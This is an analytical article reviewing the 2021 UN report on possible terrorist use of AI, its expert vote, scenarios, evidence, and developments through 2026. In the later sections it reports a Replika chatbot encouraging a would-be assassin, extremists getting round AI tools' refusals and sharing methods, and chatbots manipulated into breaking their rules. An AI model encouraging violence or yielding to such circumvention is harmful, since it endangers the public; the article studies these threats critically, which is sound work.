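# Algorithms and Terrorism: the 2021 UN report on malicious use of AI by terrorists

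## Who wrote the two reports, and how

Two United Nations bodies, the Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and the Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), wrote *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report on whether and how terrorists might use artificial intelligence (AI). They asked whether, "or perhaps better 'when'", AI will become a tool of terrorism. They found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had used AI directly, but still concluded that governments should prepare, because the technology was becoming easier to use and ordinary criminals had already taken it up. The two forewords differ a little in tone. Vladimir Voronkov, writing for UNCCT, presents the report as an "early warning", while Antonia Marie De Meo, UNICRI's director, writes that whether AI is the future of terrorism "remains to be seen".

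The same two bodies published a companion report, *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South Asia and South-East Asia. It covers how such agencies can use AI against terrorists, while the threat report covers how terrorists might use it. The companion report describes itself as introductory because its research found little public information on how ready agencies in those regions were for the technology.

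### Institutions, money and launch

UNICRI is a research institute in Turin. Its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which co-wrote both reports, has studied AI in relation to crime, terrorism and security since 2015. UNCCT belongs to the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) in New York, and Voronkov led both the Office and the Centre. UNCCT's contribution came from a unit for cyber security and new technologies, whose main job is to help member states by raising awareness of terrorist threats online and building the technical skills to meet them. This work gives UNCCT some institutional interest in the threat being real, which is relevant when its publications recommend more training.

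The joint research began in 2020, according to UNCCT and UNICRI's *Building knowledge on counter-terrorism in the age of artificial intelligence* (2021), a background note for the launch. Saudi Arabia paid for the threat report and Japan for the companion report. Saudi Arabia had earlier funded the founding of UNCCT, and UNCCT's *Semestral Report* (2025) still credits the Centre's activities to that grant. Each of the 2021 reports states that its opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the donor government.

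The launch took place on 29 June 2021, at an online event during the UN's Second Counter-Terrorism Week. Voronkov (2021), in *Statement by Mr. Vladimir Voronkov, Under-Secretary-General*, announced that his programme was "launching today two reports", and UNICRI's same-day account of the event, *Side Event on Counter-Terrorism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), confirms it. The companion report was still titled *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Combat the Terrorist Use of the Internet and Social Media* that afternoon. UNICRI's page presenting it under its present title is dated 30 June.

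Four years later, some news outlets mistook the threat report for a new one. In *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, published in the Indian daily Business Standard on 27 June 2025, Koithara dated it to May 2025. The Irish news site Gript called it "a new joint report", and Digital Watch's *Smart machines, dark intentions* attributed what is apparently the same warning about driverless vehicles to a new UN report. UNICRI's website may have contributed to the confusion. In October 2026 a listing there dated the threat report 14 October 2026, and a week later UNICRI gave the date as 21 October. It is only a guess that a changing date like this misled anyone in 2025.

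The mistake changes how readers understand the findings. The evidence in *Algorithms and Terrorism* ends in the spring of 2021, yet Koithara told readers in 2025 that no confirmed case of AI use in a terrorist attack had emerged "so far".

### Desk research and a vote

UNICRI and UNCCT relied mainly on desk research, using publicly available articles, official reports and press coverage. This method covers what journalists, courts, companies and UN monitors have published, but not what intelligence services keep secret, and its reliability depends on the quality of the published sources. UNICRI and UNCCT could cite the Security Council's own monitoring team on the central question of what the Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) and Al-Qaida had achieved with technology, but their footnotes on ISIL's supposed work on self-driving cars refer largely to motoring and gadget websites.

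They supplemented this reading with an online expert meeting on 9 February 2021. According to the executive summary, the meeting was meant to complement the conclusions of the desk research and gather ideas for the recommendations. According to the introduction, it was meant to "review and validate" the report.

Twenty-seven people took part. The authors do not name them, but they do list 21 bodies from which participants came:

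- international and regional organisations: Europol, the European Commission's home affairs department, the Council of Europe, NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the United Nations University and the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate;
- one national ministry, the Russian foreign ministry;
- universities, research bodies and think tanks: University College London, Bristol, Cambridge, Southampton, a British research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems, the Austrian Institute of Technology, Chatham House and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy;
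- companies: the security firms Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and Link11, and the consultancies AWO and Chemonics.

The list leans heavily towards Europe. It has no national institution from the Middle East, Africa or South Asia.

The organisers asked the participants how likely the malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was. Of those who answered, 44% chose "very likely" and 56% "somewhat likely", or about 12 and 15 people if all 27 voted. Nobody chose "unlikely". Business Standard's 2025 headline thus attributed the minority answer of a small panel to the UN. The participants also rated three fictional attack scenarios one by one.

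The vote shows that a group of people who work on security, technology or both took the possibility seriously. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the question, as printed, sets no time limit and does not distinguish a clumsy attempt by one person from an effective attack by an organised group. A participant who expected a single failed experiment within twenty years and one who expected a campaign within two years could both have answered "somewhat likely".

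The vote is not an independent check on the desk research either, because people who accept an invitation to validate a report on terrorist AI will mostly think the subject worth a report. Several participants' employers had also supplied sources for the report. Europol and Trend Micro had written an earlier study of criminal AI with UNICRI, and the footnotes cite publications by Link11 and Malwarebytes. All three security firms sell protection against such attacks. In chapter eight, UNICRI and UNCCT cite a warning from the researcher Renske van der Veer that consultants and private companies may profit from alarm about the threats they sell services against, but they don't mention it in chapter one, where they present the vote. The vendors do not always exaggerate the danger, though. The 2019 Malwarebytes study cited in the report found no real-world evidence of AI-enabled malware.

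Martini (2026) makes a broader criticism in *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, which analyses the language of both reports. She argues that such percentages and ratings make an imagined future look like a measured one, and so help justify security measures before there is anything to respond to. This seems right about the headline figure but is less fair to the report as a whole, which lists the participating bodies and acknowledges several times that evidence is lacking.

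### Two earlier reports

The threat report builds on two earlier works. The older, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), has 26 authors from institutions including the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, the AI company OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They looked at states and criminals as well as terrorists, and expected malicious use to grow rapidly over the following decade. They sorted the threats into three classes, which UNICRI and UNCCT summarise with terrorism in mind. Cyber threats are attacks on computer systems and data. Physical threats arise as drones, vehicles and household devices become connected and more autonomous. Political threats include disinformation, profiling and surveillance, which can be used to manipulate or control a population.

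*Algorithms and Terrorism* kept the cyber and physical classes but dropped "political" as a separate class, because a political motive is already part of what most people mean by terrorism, along with social, ideological and religious ones. A hacked power station and a fake video would both be "political" if terrorists were behind them, so the label would not distinguish one use from another. Brundage and colleagues had also noted that the classes overlap, since a cyberattack can cause physical damage.

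*Algorithms and Terrorism* replaces the political category with three headings closer to what terrorist groups do: financing, propaganda and disinformation, and "other operational tactics", which include surveillance and forged passports. It describes sixteen possible uses of AI under the resulting five headings. Six concern cyberattacks and three concern physical attacks. Propaganda, which had been central to the political category, gets a single entry, on deepfakes (audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to pass for real) and other manipulated content. A reader who goes by the table of contents will therefore think mainly of hacking, but the number of entries does not measure importance, and the report states explicitly that the list does not indicate likelihood.

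The second predecessor is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, which Europol, Trend Micro and UNICRI published in November 2020. It dealt with criminals in general and grew partly out of a workshop that March with cybercrime investigators, advisers to Europol and the International Criminal Court. UNICRI and UNCCT call its findings their "point of departure". Odhran McCarthy, one of the study's seven authors, was also UNICRI's contact for the 2021 launch.

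Much of the threat report rests on an inference from the 2020 study. The authors had no clear case of terrorists using AI, so they looked at cybercriminals, whom they regard as early adopters of technology, and asked which of their practices terrorists might copy or buy. The strength of this inference depends on how alike the two groups are. Criminals want money and can try a new technique on thousands of victims at little cost. A terrorist group may get only one chance at an attack, so it has more reason to prefer a weapon it already knows.

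### What counts as terrorist use of AI

UNICRI and UNCCT distinguish several ways terrorists can interact with a technology, but they scatter the definitions over three chapters and a footnote.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Employing a technology for its intended purpose | A terrorist writes to associates through a messaging app |
| Misuse | Employing it against its terms and conditions | Inciting violence on a social media platform |
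| Malicious use | Either of these, with intent to harm | Employing AI to make an attack more effective |
| Abuse | Attacking or deceiving an AI system that someone else runs | Altering a road sign so that a self-driving system misreads it |
| Direct use | Deliberately employing AI to improve or amplify an attack | The authors found no clear case |

The finding that terrorists had not used AI holds only for "direct" use. AI corrects spelling in text messages, unlocks phones by recognising faces and improves search results, so almost any terrorist with a smartphone has used it, perhaps without knowing. *Algorithms and Terrorism* reasonably excludes this kind of everyday use.

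*Algorithms and Terrorism* explains direct use with the example of an attack, but its list of malicious uses also includes propaganda, fundraising and forged documents. A group that made a recruitment video with AI would be using AI maliciously. Whether it would be using AI "directly" depends on how much one reads into the words "for instance" in the report's explanation. Anyone who wants to test the 2021 finding against later events has to settle this first.

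*Algorithms and Terrorism* also uses a broader category, "AI-related technology", which includes drones even when a person flies them by hand, because drones can have some autonomy and could be given more. The report therefore treats ISIL's drones as a sign of interest in AI and related technologies, although it adds that terrorists' use of drones was still rare, unsophisticated and heavily dependent on human control.

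### AI as it looked in early 2021

UNICRI and UNCCT were writing about AI that was much more limited than the systems of a few years later. They describe all existing systems as "narrow", meaning that each performed one task, such as playing chess or analysing medical images, and did badly outside it. They say experts were still debating artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can.

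The threat report gives most prominence to systems that recognise or generate images. It explains image generation through generative adversarial networks, a design from 2014 that pairs two neural networks (programs that learn from examples). One network produces new images in the style of its training data. The other is given a mix of real and generated images and tries to pick out the fakes. As the first network learns to get past the second, its images become harder to tell from real ones. The report dates deepfakes to 2017 and traces them to this technique.

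Algorithms and Terrorism is weaker on language. It names recurrent networks, which process words in sequence, as the usual design for language tasks, and credits adversarial networks with generating text as well as pictures. Neither statement fitted the leading language models of 2021, which used a design called the transformer. One of these was GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI released in 2020. The report mentions it only once, in the pages on propaganda, noting concerns that such a system could write recruitment messages or disinformation tailored to particular readers. It describes chatbots as still working best in "very narrow contexts with repetitive elements", such as customer service, but OpenAI released ChatGPT seventeen months after the launch event.

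## The case that terrorists will turn to AI

AI was limited in early 2021, but the participants in the expert meeting gave four reasons to worry about terrorists using it. UNICRI and UNCCT set out these reasons at the start of the threat report.

### Four reasons for concern

The strongest reason is that AI was getting easier to obtain. Software that had once taken a large budget and a team of specialists was becoming free to download, and people with modest skills could use it. A group without those skills could pay someone else, since criminals already sold hacking as a service. UNICRI and UNCCT give an example of how little this might cost. In November 2020 a digital rights activist reportedly answered an advertisement on the messaging app Telegram, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and received a record of her own movements from Moscow's facial recognition system. Terrorists may therefore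 not need AI of their own if they can buy access to someone else's. Access has widened a great deal since then, although Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that an attacker's existing skill still largely determines what AI adds. Novices managed to build malicious tools, but with limited success.

The participants also pointed out that a program able to run one attack can often run many at once, so defenders have to prepare for more attacks as well as better ones. Their main example was a swarm of drones flying together without pilots.

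Terrorists also have an advantage over defenders because they need to succeed only once, and even a failed attack can frighten people, so a group might gain from a clumsy attempt. Police and intelligence agencies must consider privacy and other rights before they use AI, which terrorists are unlikely to do. These advantages apply to terrorism with any weapon, however, and defenders can use AI too. UNICRI and UNCCT acknowledge that AI already played a considerable part in cybersecurity, and Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how AI that finds weaknesses in software can help the people who defend it.

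The last reason is society's growing dependence on data and connected systems. Hospitals, energy suppliers and even nuclear facilities rely on them, so an attack on a computer can do more damage than it once could. This gives terrorists more targets, whether or not they use AI. So only two of the four reasons, access and scale, are about what AI would add to a terrorist's abilities.

UNICRI and UNCCT support these reasons with examples. The attackers in Mumbai in 2008 used satellite navigation, mobile phones and the internet to coordinate, which was novel at the time. The gunman in Christchurch in 2019 broadcast his attack live on Facebook. Terrorists have also adapted when companies tried to stop them. One 49-minute propaganda video got onto Facebook by opening with 30 seconds of a French news channel. In his foreword, Voronkov goes further than the report's evidence when he writes that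 terrorists are early adopters of emerging technologies and that "AI is no exception".

### Signs of interest

There was little direct evidence that terrorists wanted AI. In 2016 a video, apparently made by ISIL in Syria, showed a car with mannequins inside to make it look as if it had a driver. UNICRI and UNCCT call this a "rudimentary version of a self-driving car", but someone was steering it by remote control. The video is therefore evidence that ISIL wanted a driverless car, but not that it had any AI. Soon afterwards a senior researcher at the security company F-Secure said there was evidence that ISIL was developing self-driving cars to replace suicide bombers. In 2018 British prosecutors said that two ISIL supporters had planned to use a driverless car in an attack. Neither alleged effort is known to have led to an attack.

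The second video, from March 2020, is even weaker evidence of an ambition to use AI. An ISIL supporter posted it on Rocket.Chat, a platform the group used, to explain facial recognition. The video's message was that the authorities could identify people who had covered or blurred their faces, which would help them foil plots and make arrests. It probably exaggerated what the technology could do. UNICRI and UNCCT conclude that terrorists were following AI "at least at a superficial level", which seems fair, but the supporter was warning others about police use of AI, not proposing that they use it themselves.

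ISIL's drones are much better evidence of how fast a group can adopt a technology. ISIL had used drones since about 2016 and reportedly set up a special unit for them. In what was apparently its first attack with an armed drone, it killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French special forces soldiers in northern Iraq. In 2017 it boasted that its drones had killed or wounded 39 soldiers in one week. UNICRI and UNCCT, citing a 2017 literature review by Truls Tønnessen, say ISIL went from its first evident interest in drones to using them successfully in less than a year.

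This precedent fits AI best where a group can buy or download a finished tool. A commercial drone is ready to fly when it arrives, but in 2021 much of AI still required someone to gather data, train a model and make it work reliably. Interest in a technology also doesn't always lead to an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought two remote-controlled aircraft in the early 1990s for a plot that it never carried out.

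### Sixteen possible uses

The table lists the threat report's sixteen uses, with the nearest thing to a real case that UNICRI and UNCCT cite in each group.

| Group | Possible uses | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Denial-of-service attacks; malware; ransomware; password guessing; defeating the "are you human?" tests on websites; encryption and decryption | A 2018 attack on the online marketplace TaskRabbit, reportedly with AI in control of the attacking computers |
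| Physical attack | Autonomous vehicles; drones with facial recognition; genetically targeted biological weapons | ISIL's drones, which people flew by hand |
| Financing | Audio deepfakes; cryptocurrency trading | A 2019 fraud in which a caller imitated a chief executive's voice |
| Propaganda and disinformation | Deepfakes and other manipulated content | Deepfake pornography, the main use of the technique at the time |
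| Other tactics | Surveillance; fake online identities; morphed passports; online social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or money) | "Katie Jones", a fake LinkedIn profile of 2019 with a computer-generated face, possibly the work of spies |

None of these cases involves a terrorist using AI. Most entries combine something terrorists already do without AI and a way that others have used it or might use it. For example, ISIL launched its first successful denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with requests until they stop working, in late 2016 and early 2017. UNICRI and UNCCT do not describe the tool it used as using AI. The example of AI use comes from the TaskRabbit hacker, and the reader has to imagine ISIL adopting his methods.

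The standard for inclusion was also low. UNICRI and UNCCT admit that automated trading programs had achieved "no major success", and they included cryptocurrency trading because it came up so often on underground forums. They say that researchers still lacked the genetic knowledge needed to target an ethnic group with a disease.

### Deepfakes

Of all these techniques, deepfakes had the clearest record of harm. In the 2019 fraud, the head of a British firm got a call from someone who sounded like his superior at the parent company and asked him to send $244,000 to a supplier in Hungary. Someone tried the same trick on an American technology company in July 2020. Terrorists could raise money this way, or obtain information by posing as an official. For propaganda, UNICRI and UNCCT imagine a fake video of a politician insulting a community, made to anger its members and recruit some of them.

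*Algorithms and Terrorism* cites no case of a terrorist group doing either. It notes that deepfake videos usually didn't stay online long, although a few hours might be enough to cause panic.

Algorithms and Terrorism makes a more interesting argument that the possibility of deepfakes does damage even when no one has made one. Once people know that any recording might be fake, someone caught on camera can dismiss real footage and escape responsibility. UNICRI and UNCCT consider this general loss of trust worse than any particular piece of disinformation. It is less clear that terrorists would benefit most. Politicians and officials with something to deny are the obvious beneficiaries, while a group that films its attacks to spread fear needs viewers to believe the film. Terrorists who mainly want to weaken confidence in the state would have more to gain.

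### Vehicles and drones

Vehicles are already a common terrorist weapon. Attackers drove into crowds in Berlin in 2016 and Barcelona in 2017, and a bomb in an ambulance killed 103 people in Kabul in 2018. A self-driving car would let a group attack from a distance without losing a member to death or arrest. Such cars were already in use by November 2019, when the Google affiliate Waymo began running taxis without a safety driver in Phoenix, Arizona.

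But self-driving cars are built to detect pedestrians and to brake or steer around them, and UNICRI and UNCCT accept that these features could frustrate an attempt to use one as a weapon. The features would hinder ramming attacks more than car bombs. UNICRI and UNCCT do not estimate how much protection they would give.

UNICRI and UNCCT thought autonomous drones might arrive sooner than driverless cars, because drones face fewer variables in the air and simpler laws. Researchers had already built control systems that let drones perform acrobatics without a pilot. The most frightening version is a drone that finds its victim by facial recognition, but the evidence for it consists largely of a film. *Slaughterbots*, released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, shows swarms of tiny armed drones hunting people down and drew about three million views. No such product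 was on sale in 2021. Some commercial drones could recognise a face, but only to unlock the controls or follow their owner. UNICRI and UNCCT nevertheless thought that a person with the right knowledge could put the parts together.

### Cyberattacks and the SNAP_R experiment

Cyberattacks have the most technical evidence, much of it from researchers showing what could be done. In 2018 IBM demonstrated DeepLocker, malware that stays hidden until it recognises its intended victim's face or voice. In a 2017 study, a neural network trained on leaked passwords helped to crack 27% of a set of LinkedIn passwords. UNICRI and UNCCT give no figure for ordinary guessing programs on the same set, so their account does not show how much the AI added. They describe the one real attack they cite, on TaskRabbit, as a denial-of-service attack that led to a data breach affecting 3.75 million users. This example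 is also hard to interpret, because overloading a website does not in itself expose data.

One experiment did compare a machine with a person. In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, built SNAP_R, a program that wrote tweets to suit particular Twitter users and added a link. This imitated spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to one victim to get them to click something harmful. A Forbes journalist competed against the program for two hours. UNICRI and UNCCT report that the machine succeeded with 275 of 819 targets and the journalist with 49 of 129.

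On those figures, the journalist had a slightly higher success rate than the machine, 38% against 34%, and the machine outperformed him only because it was faster. The slides from the researchers' own conference talk, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016), list the same 49 clicks for the journalist but from about 200 targets, which lowers his success rate to about 25%.

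| | Machine | Person, per UNICRI and UNCCT | Person, per Seymour and Tully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 819 | 129 | about 200 |
| Messages a minute | 6.75 or 6.85 | 1.075 | 1.67 |
| Clicks | 275 | 49 | 49 |
| Success rate | 34% | 38% | about 25% |
| Clicks a minute | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lower count, 129, was already circulating early on. UNICRI and UNCCT took their figures from the journalist's own article, and Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence* (2017) repeats them, but also says the machine had a "substantially better conversion rate", which those figures contradict. It isn't clear which count is right. If it was 129, the difference in success rates is small enough that it could be due to chance. If it was about 200, the machine was probably more persuasive as well as faster. The machine's advantage in speed holds under either count, because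 it collected between five and six times as many clicks in the same time.

The contest was a weak test of the machine, because the journalist copied and pasted messages to different hashtags. A patient attacker who studied each victim might have done better. Seymour and Tully's paper of the same title (2016) offers a more useful comparison. In a trial on 90 users, the program succeeded 30% to 66% of the time, compared with 5–14% in earlier studies of mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand. The range is wide because the researchers could not tell how many clicks came from bots. Even the low end suggests that a machine could send tailored messages in bulk and still do better than ordinary mass phishing.

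This kind of speed is most useful to someone who needs a few replies from a large audience, such as a thief or a recruiter. It would be less useful to a group trying to get into one particular power station.

### Three scenarios

The participants in the expert meeting rated the three fictional scenarios on a scale from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

- **An attack on a vaccine supply (3.1).** Terrorists use AI to break into a hospital's network and secretly spoil its vaccines during a pandemic. They then release a fake recording in which the prime minister seems to admit that the vaccine does not work.
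- **A drone swarm (2.8).** Five armed drones with facial recognition find and kill a well-known critic of a terrorist group in a crowded square.
- **Morphed passports (3.8).** A violent extremist group buys passports from hackers, each with a photograph that blends two faces so that more than one person can use it. Its members cross borders with them and prepare a series of bombings in a neighbouring capital.

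The passport scenario, the least spectacular of the stories, scored highest. In it, a criminal supplier uses AI for a single task, for a fee, and the bombs are ordinary. Terrorists also have a long record of travelling on false papers, as several of the 9/11 hijackers did. The vaccine plot requires password guessing, decryption, facial recognition and a convincing deepfake to succeed in sequence. Each extra step should make a story less likely, but this cannot fully explain the scores, because the vaccine plot still scored above the simpler drone attack.

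The ratings are averages from a small group, published without any indication of how much its members disagreed, so the gap between 2.8 and 3.1 may mean nothing. Passports, which the experts thought the most likely threat, have a more substantial lead. Governments could reduce this threat with an administrative rule, and some had already begun to require people to have their passport photographs taken at the passport office, which makes it harder to submit a blended one.

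### The failure of imagination

UNICRI and UNCCT concede that the evidence does not settle whether terrorists have the intention or the ability to use AI. They recommend erring on the side of caution, and support this by citing the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The inquiry found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It ranked the failure of imagination as the most important in its executive summary, excerpted in OnTheIssues' *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004).

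The precedent is a good argument for some preparation. A threat that has never materialised leaves no record of attacks, so anyone who waits for such a record before preparing will always be too late for the first attack. Thinking through a possible attack takes little effort, and it may expose a weakness worth fixing anyway.

The slogan simplifies the inquiry's account, however. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* describes the suicide hijacking of an airliner as "imaginable, and imagined". Analysts at the American aviation regulator considered such an attack in August 1999 and judged it a last resort, because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for prisoners. Military planners thought of having a hijacked airliner crash into the Pentagon in an exercise but dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism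 at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings.

The appeal to imagination therefore doesn't show which imagined threat deserves money and staff. It justifies preparing for morphed passports and genetically targeted weapons equally well, along with many attacks that involve no AI. To choose between them, a government needs to estimate how likely each is, how much harm it would do and what a defence would cost. A witness before a congressional committee, whose testimony Brookings published as *The 9/11 Commission Report*, agreed that imagination was critical but argued that intelligence work also depends on good judgement, ordinary police work and a sensible allocation of resources.

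Such judgements can be wrong, as the regulator's was in 1999. The 9/11 Commission described a four-step method for analysts rather than concluding that they should stop making such judgements. The steps were to imagine how an attack might happen, work out what signs would reveal the most dangerous versions, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences. For a suicide hijacking, one sign would have been suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. FBI agents reported possible extremists in flight training in the summer of 2001, but nobody had set up the system to look for such signs. UNICRI and UNCCT take the first step for sixteen uses of AI, but they do not work out what signs would show that a group was moving towards any of them.

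## The case for doubt, and the record since 2021

Shortly before UNICRI and UNCCT reported no clear evidence of direct use of AI by terrorists, the Security Council's monitoring team on ISIL and Al-Qaida had come to a similar view. Governments were worried about terrorists' use of technology in finance, weapons and social media, but the team judged in February 2021 that neither group had made significant progress in late 2020. This only partly supports the UNICRI and UNCCT finding, because the team was assessing technology in general and looked at two networks over a few months, which leaves out far-right extremists.

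UNICRI and UNCCT did not take the lack of evidence to mean that terrorists lacked interest, and their wording grows stronger through the report. In chapter five they write that they have found no concrete evidence of terrorists' interest in AI. In chapter eight they refer to "early signs of interest" and, two pages later, to "increasing interest", but they add no new signs to those in chapter five.

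### Why terrorists keep to guns and bombs

Much of the sceptical case comes from the threat report itself. UNICRI and UNCCT cite the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman's point that terrorist groups have relied on firearms and explosives for more than a century because these weapons are effective and dependable. Lone attackers in particular tend to drive vehicles into crowds or use things they can buy in an ordinary shop, such as kitchen knives.

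*Algorithms and Terrorism* also uses two lists from the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studied what makes a new weapon attractive to non-state groups. The first says the weapon should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide and effective. UNICRI and UNCCT thought AI did not necessarily fit this list, because making it work took considerable time, money and effort. AI fitted the second list better, which includes usefulness in many settings, a place in a cluster of technologies that strengthen one another, symbolic power and the potential for unexpected uses. AI in 2021 therefore looked like something terrorists might find exciting but would have trouble using.

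*Algorithms and Terrorism* illustrates this difficulty with figures from business. It cites estimates that 87% of data science projects never reach production and that 56% of chief executives expected no return on AI for three to five years. UNICRI and UNCCT attribute the second figure to chief executives worldwide, although the headline of the article they cite refers to manufacturers. Neither figure is a good guide to terrorism, because an attacker may need a system to work only once, whereas a company needs it to work every day and earn back its cost.

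Renske van der Veer warns about consultants and companies with an interest in alarm. She adds that people without technical training find it hard to tell a biased claim from a neutral one, and most officials who read threat assessments lack that training. Her warning is a reason to ask for a named case and check who supplied it, though it does not show that any particular claim is false.

### Intention and capability

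UNICRI and UNCCT define a threat as a combination of intention and capability, and they assess each in turn.

*Algorithms and Terrorism* acknowledges that terrorists' intentions are hard to know, so it uses Cronin's lists to assess whether AI would suit terrorists instead. The results are mixed. The report then points to ISIL's drones and the long history of groups adopting new tools, and concludes that it is "perhaps prudent" to consider that some groups intend to explore AI. A weakness of this method is that its assessments of intention and capability are not independent. Whether a tool suits a group depends largely on how easy it is to use, and ease of use is also half of capability, so both would rise if AI became simpler.

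UNICRI and UNCCT are more definite about capability. Experts generally thought that ISIL lacked the skill, money or organisation for sophisticated cyberattacks. Its hacking arm, the United Cyber Caliphate, used the methods of "script kiddies", people who run other people's programs without really understanding them. Free software such as Google's TensorFlow let people build a simple facial recognition model without advanced skills, but UNICRI and UNCCT accept that access alone is not enough.

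Paying criminals was one way around the problem, and *Algorithms and Terrorism* describes others. Some organisations inspired by Al-Qaida and ISIL had already worked with hackers who did not share their agenda, and a group could also seize or buy autonomous weapons from a war zone. None of this had happened with AI, so this part of the assessment covers what a group could do if it found a willing seller or partner.

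UNICRI and UNCCT state their conclusion in a sentence with one negative too many. Taken literally, it means terrorists will probably not use AI. Their advice to err on the side of caution is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to keep monitoring the threat, but it is not evidence about the threat. The assessment relies on this advice at both points where evidence is lacking.

### Abuse as the nearer danger

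Chapter eight ends with a different argument from Andy Patel, a researcher at F-Secure, who thought terrorists were more likely to attack other people's AI systems than to use AI in their own attacks. UNICRI and UNCCT agree that such abuse is "perhaps more within the existing capabilities" of terrorists. This is plausible, because confusing a system usually takes less skill than building one, and every new system in a hospital or a car is another target.

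Some of the report's examples fit the argument well. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages soon after its release. In 2020, an artist in Berlin made Google Maps show a traffic jam on empty streets, and hackers altered a speed limit sign so that two Teslas accelerated far above the limit. Other examples are ordinary hacking. Researchers disabled the brakes of a Ford in 2013 and stopped a Jeep on a motorway in 2015 without having to deceive any AI. A study of Manhattan calculated that hacking 10–20% of cars at rush hour could make half the city almost inaccessible, but the kind of car it assumed did not yet exist in such numbers.

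The report's most alarming example has not held up. In February 2021, the day before the expert meeting, a Florida sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison the water supply in the town of Oldsmar. UNICRI and UNCCT present this as a traditional cyberattack that shows how much harm an attack on infrastructure could do, so even by their account it did not involve AI. In 2023 the town's former manager said an employee had probably caused the incident by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. UNICRI and UNCCT could not have known this, but the case no longer supports their argument.

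None of the people in these examples was a terrorist. Terrorists have since started persuading chatbots to break their own rules, a kind of abuse the threat report does not discuss.

### What officials reported in 2025 and 2026

The UN Security Council's monitoring team had seen little progress in 2020, but its *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes terrorist groups as more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda. They had become good at combining AI tools and visual effects in material meant to radicalise and recruit, and they used AI translation to reach audiences in several languages quickly. The team also reports that the Somali group Al-Shabaab used AI, along with encrypted messaging and satellite phones, to keep its operations secure, but it does not explain how the group used AI.

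This is the clearest official statement that the 2021 finding is out of date, at least if propaganda counts as direct use. The team added that the change "did not represent a step change in capability". The team relies on what governments choose to tell it, and readers cannot check the underlying intelligence.

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) reports that extremists used image, audio and video generators to make deepfakes, memes and other propaganda. Much of it was hateful but legal, because most AI tools refuse to produce illegal content. Some users got round these refusals and shared their methods. Extremists also used chatbots to recruit and to spread propaganda, and used AI applications for preliminary research before attacks. Europol's passage on AI gives no numbers and describes no particular plot, so it doesn't show how common such research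 was.

The figures on attacks are more precise, and they support Hoffman. EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, down from 58 in 2024. There were 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arson attacks and five shootings. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. Someone who attacks strangers with a knife gains little from AI during the attack. AI-made propaganda may have helped to persuade them beforehand, but Europol's attack figures cannot show whether it did.

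Senior UN officials have used broader language. Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of UNOCT, told the Security Council in February 2026 that terrorist groups increasingly used AI to radicalise and recruit people, including children, as UN News (2026) reported. By June the acting head was also saying that Al-Qaida, ISIL and their affiliates used AI and other new technologies to "mobilise resources", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Neither account includes an example. The statements show how UNOCT sees the threat but add little to the monitoring team's more careful wording.

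Individual examples of propaganda are easier to judge because the material is public. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, ISIL supporters began circulating news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. On the far right, users made English versions of Hitler's speeches in an imitation of his voice, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found that such clips drew millions of views. AI clearly made this material cheaper to produce. View counts do not show that it recruited anyone, and some viewers were presumably curious.

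### Attackers who consulted chatbots

*Algorithms and Terrorism* does not cover the possibility that an attacker might talk to a chatbot. The first well-known case came six months after the report's launch. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A British court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which had encouraged him when he described his plan. He had already applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, so the chatbot did not give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve. The evidence is good because prosecutors had the messages, but they charged him under the Treason Act rather than with terrorism.

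In January 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the explosion, and the local sheriff called this a "game changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information already on the internet, along with warnings. Police had the records, so there is little doubt that he used ChatGPT, but it is much less clear that this mattered, because he had served for years in the US Army's special forces. The FBI treated the death as a suicide and found no link to a terrorist group.

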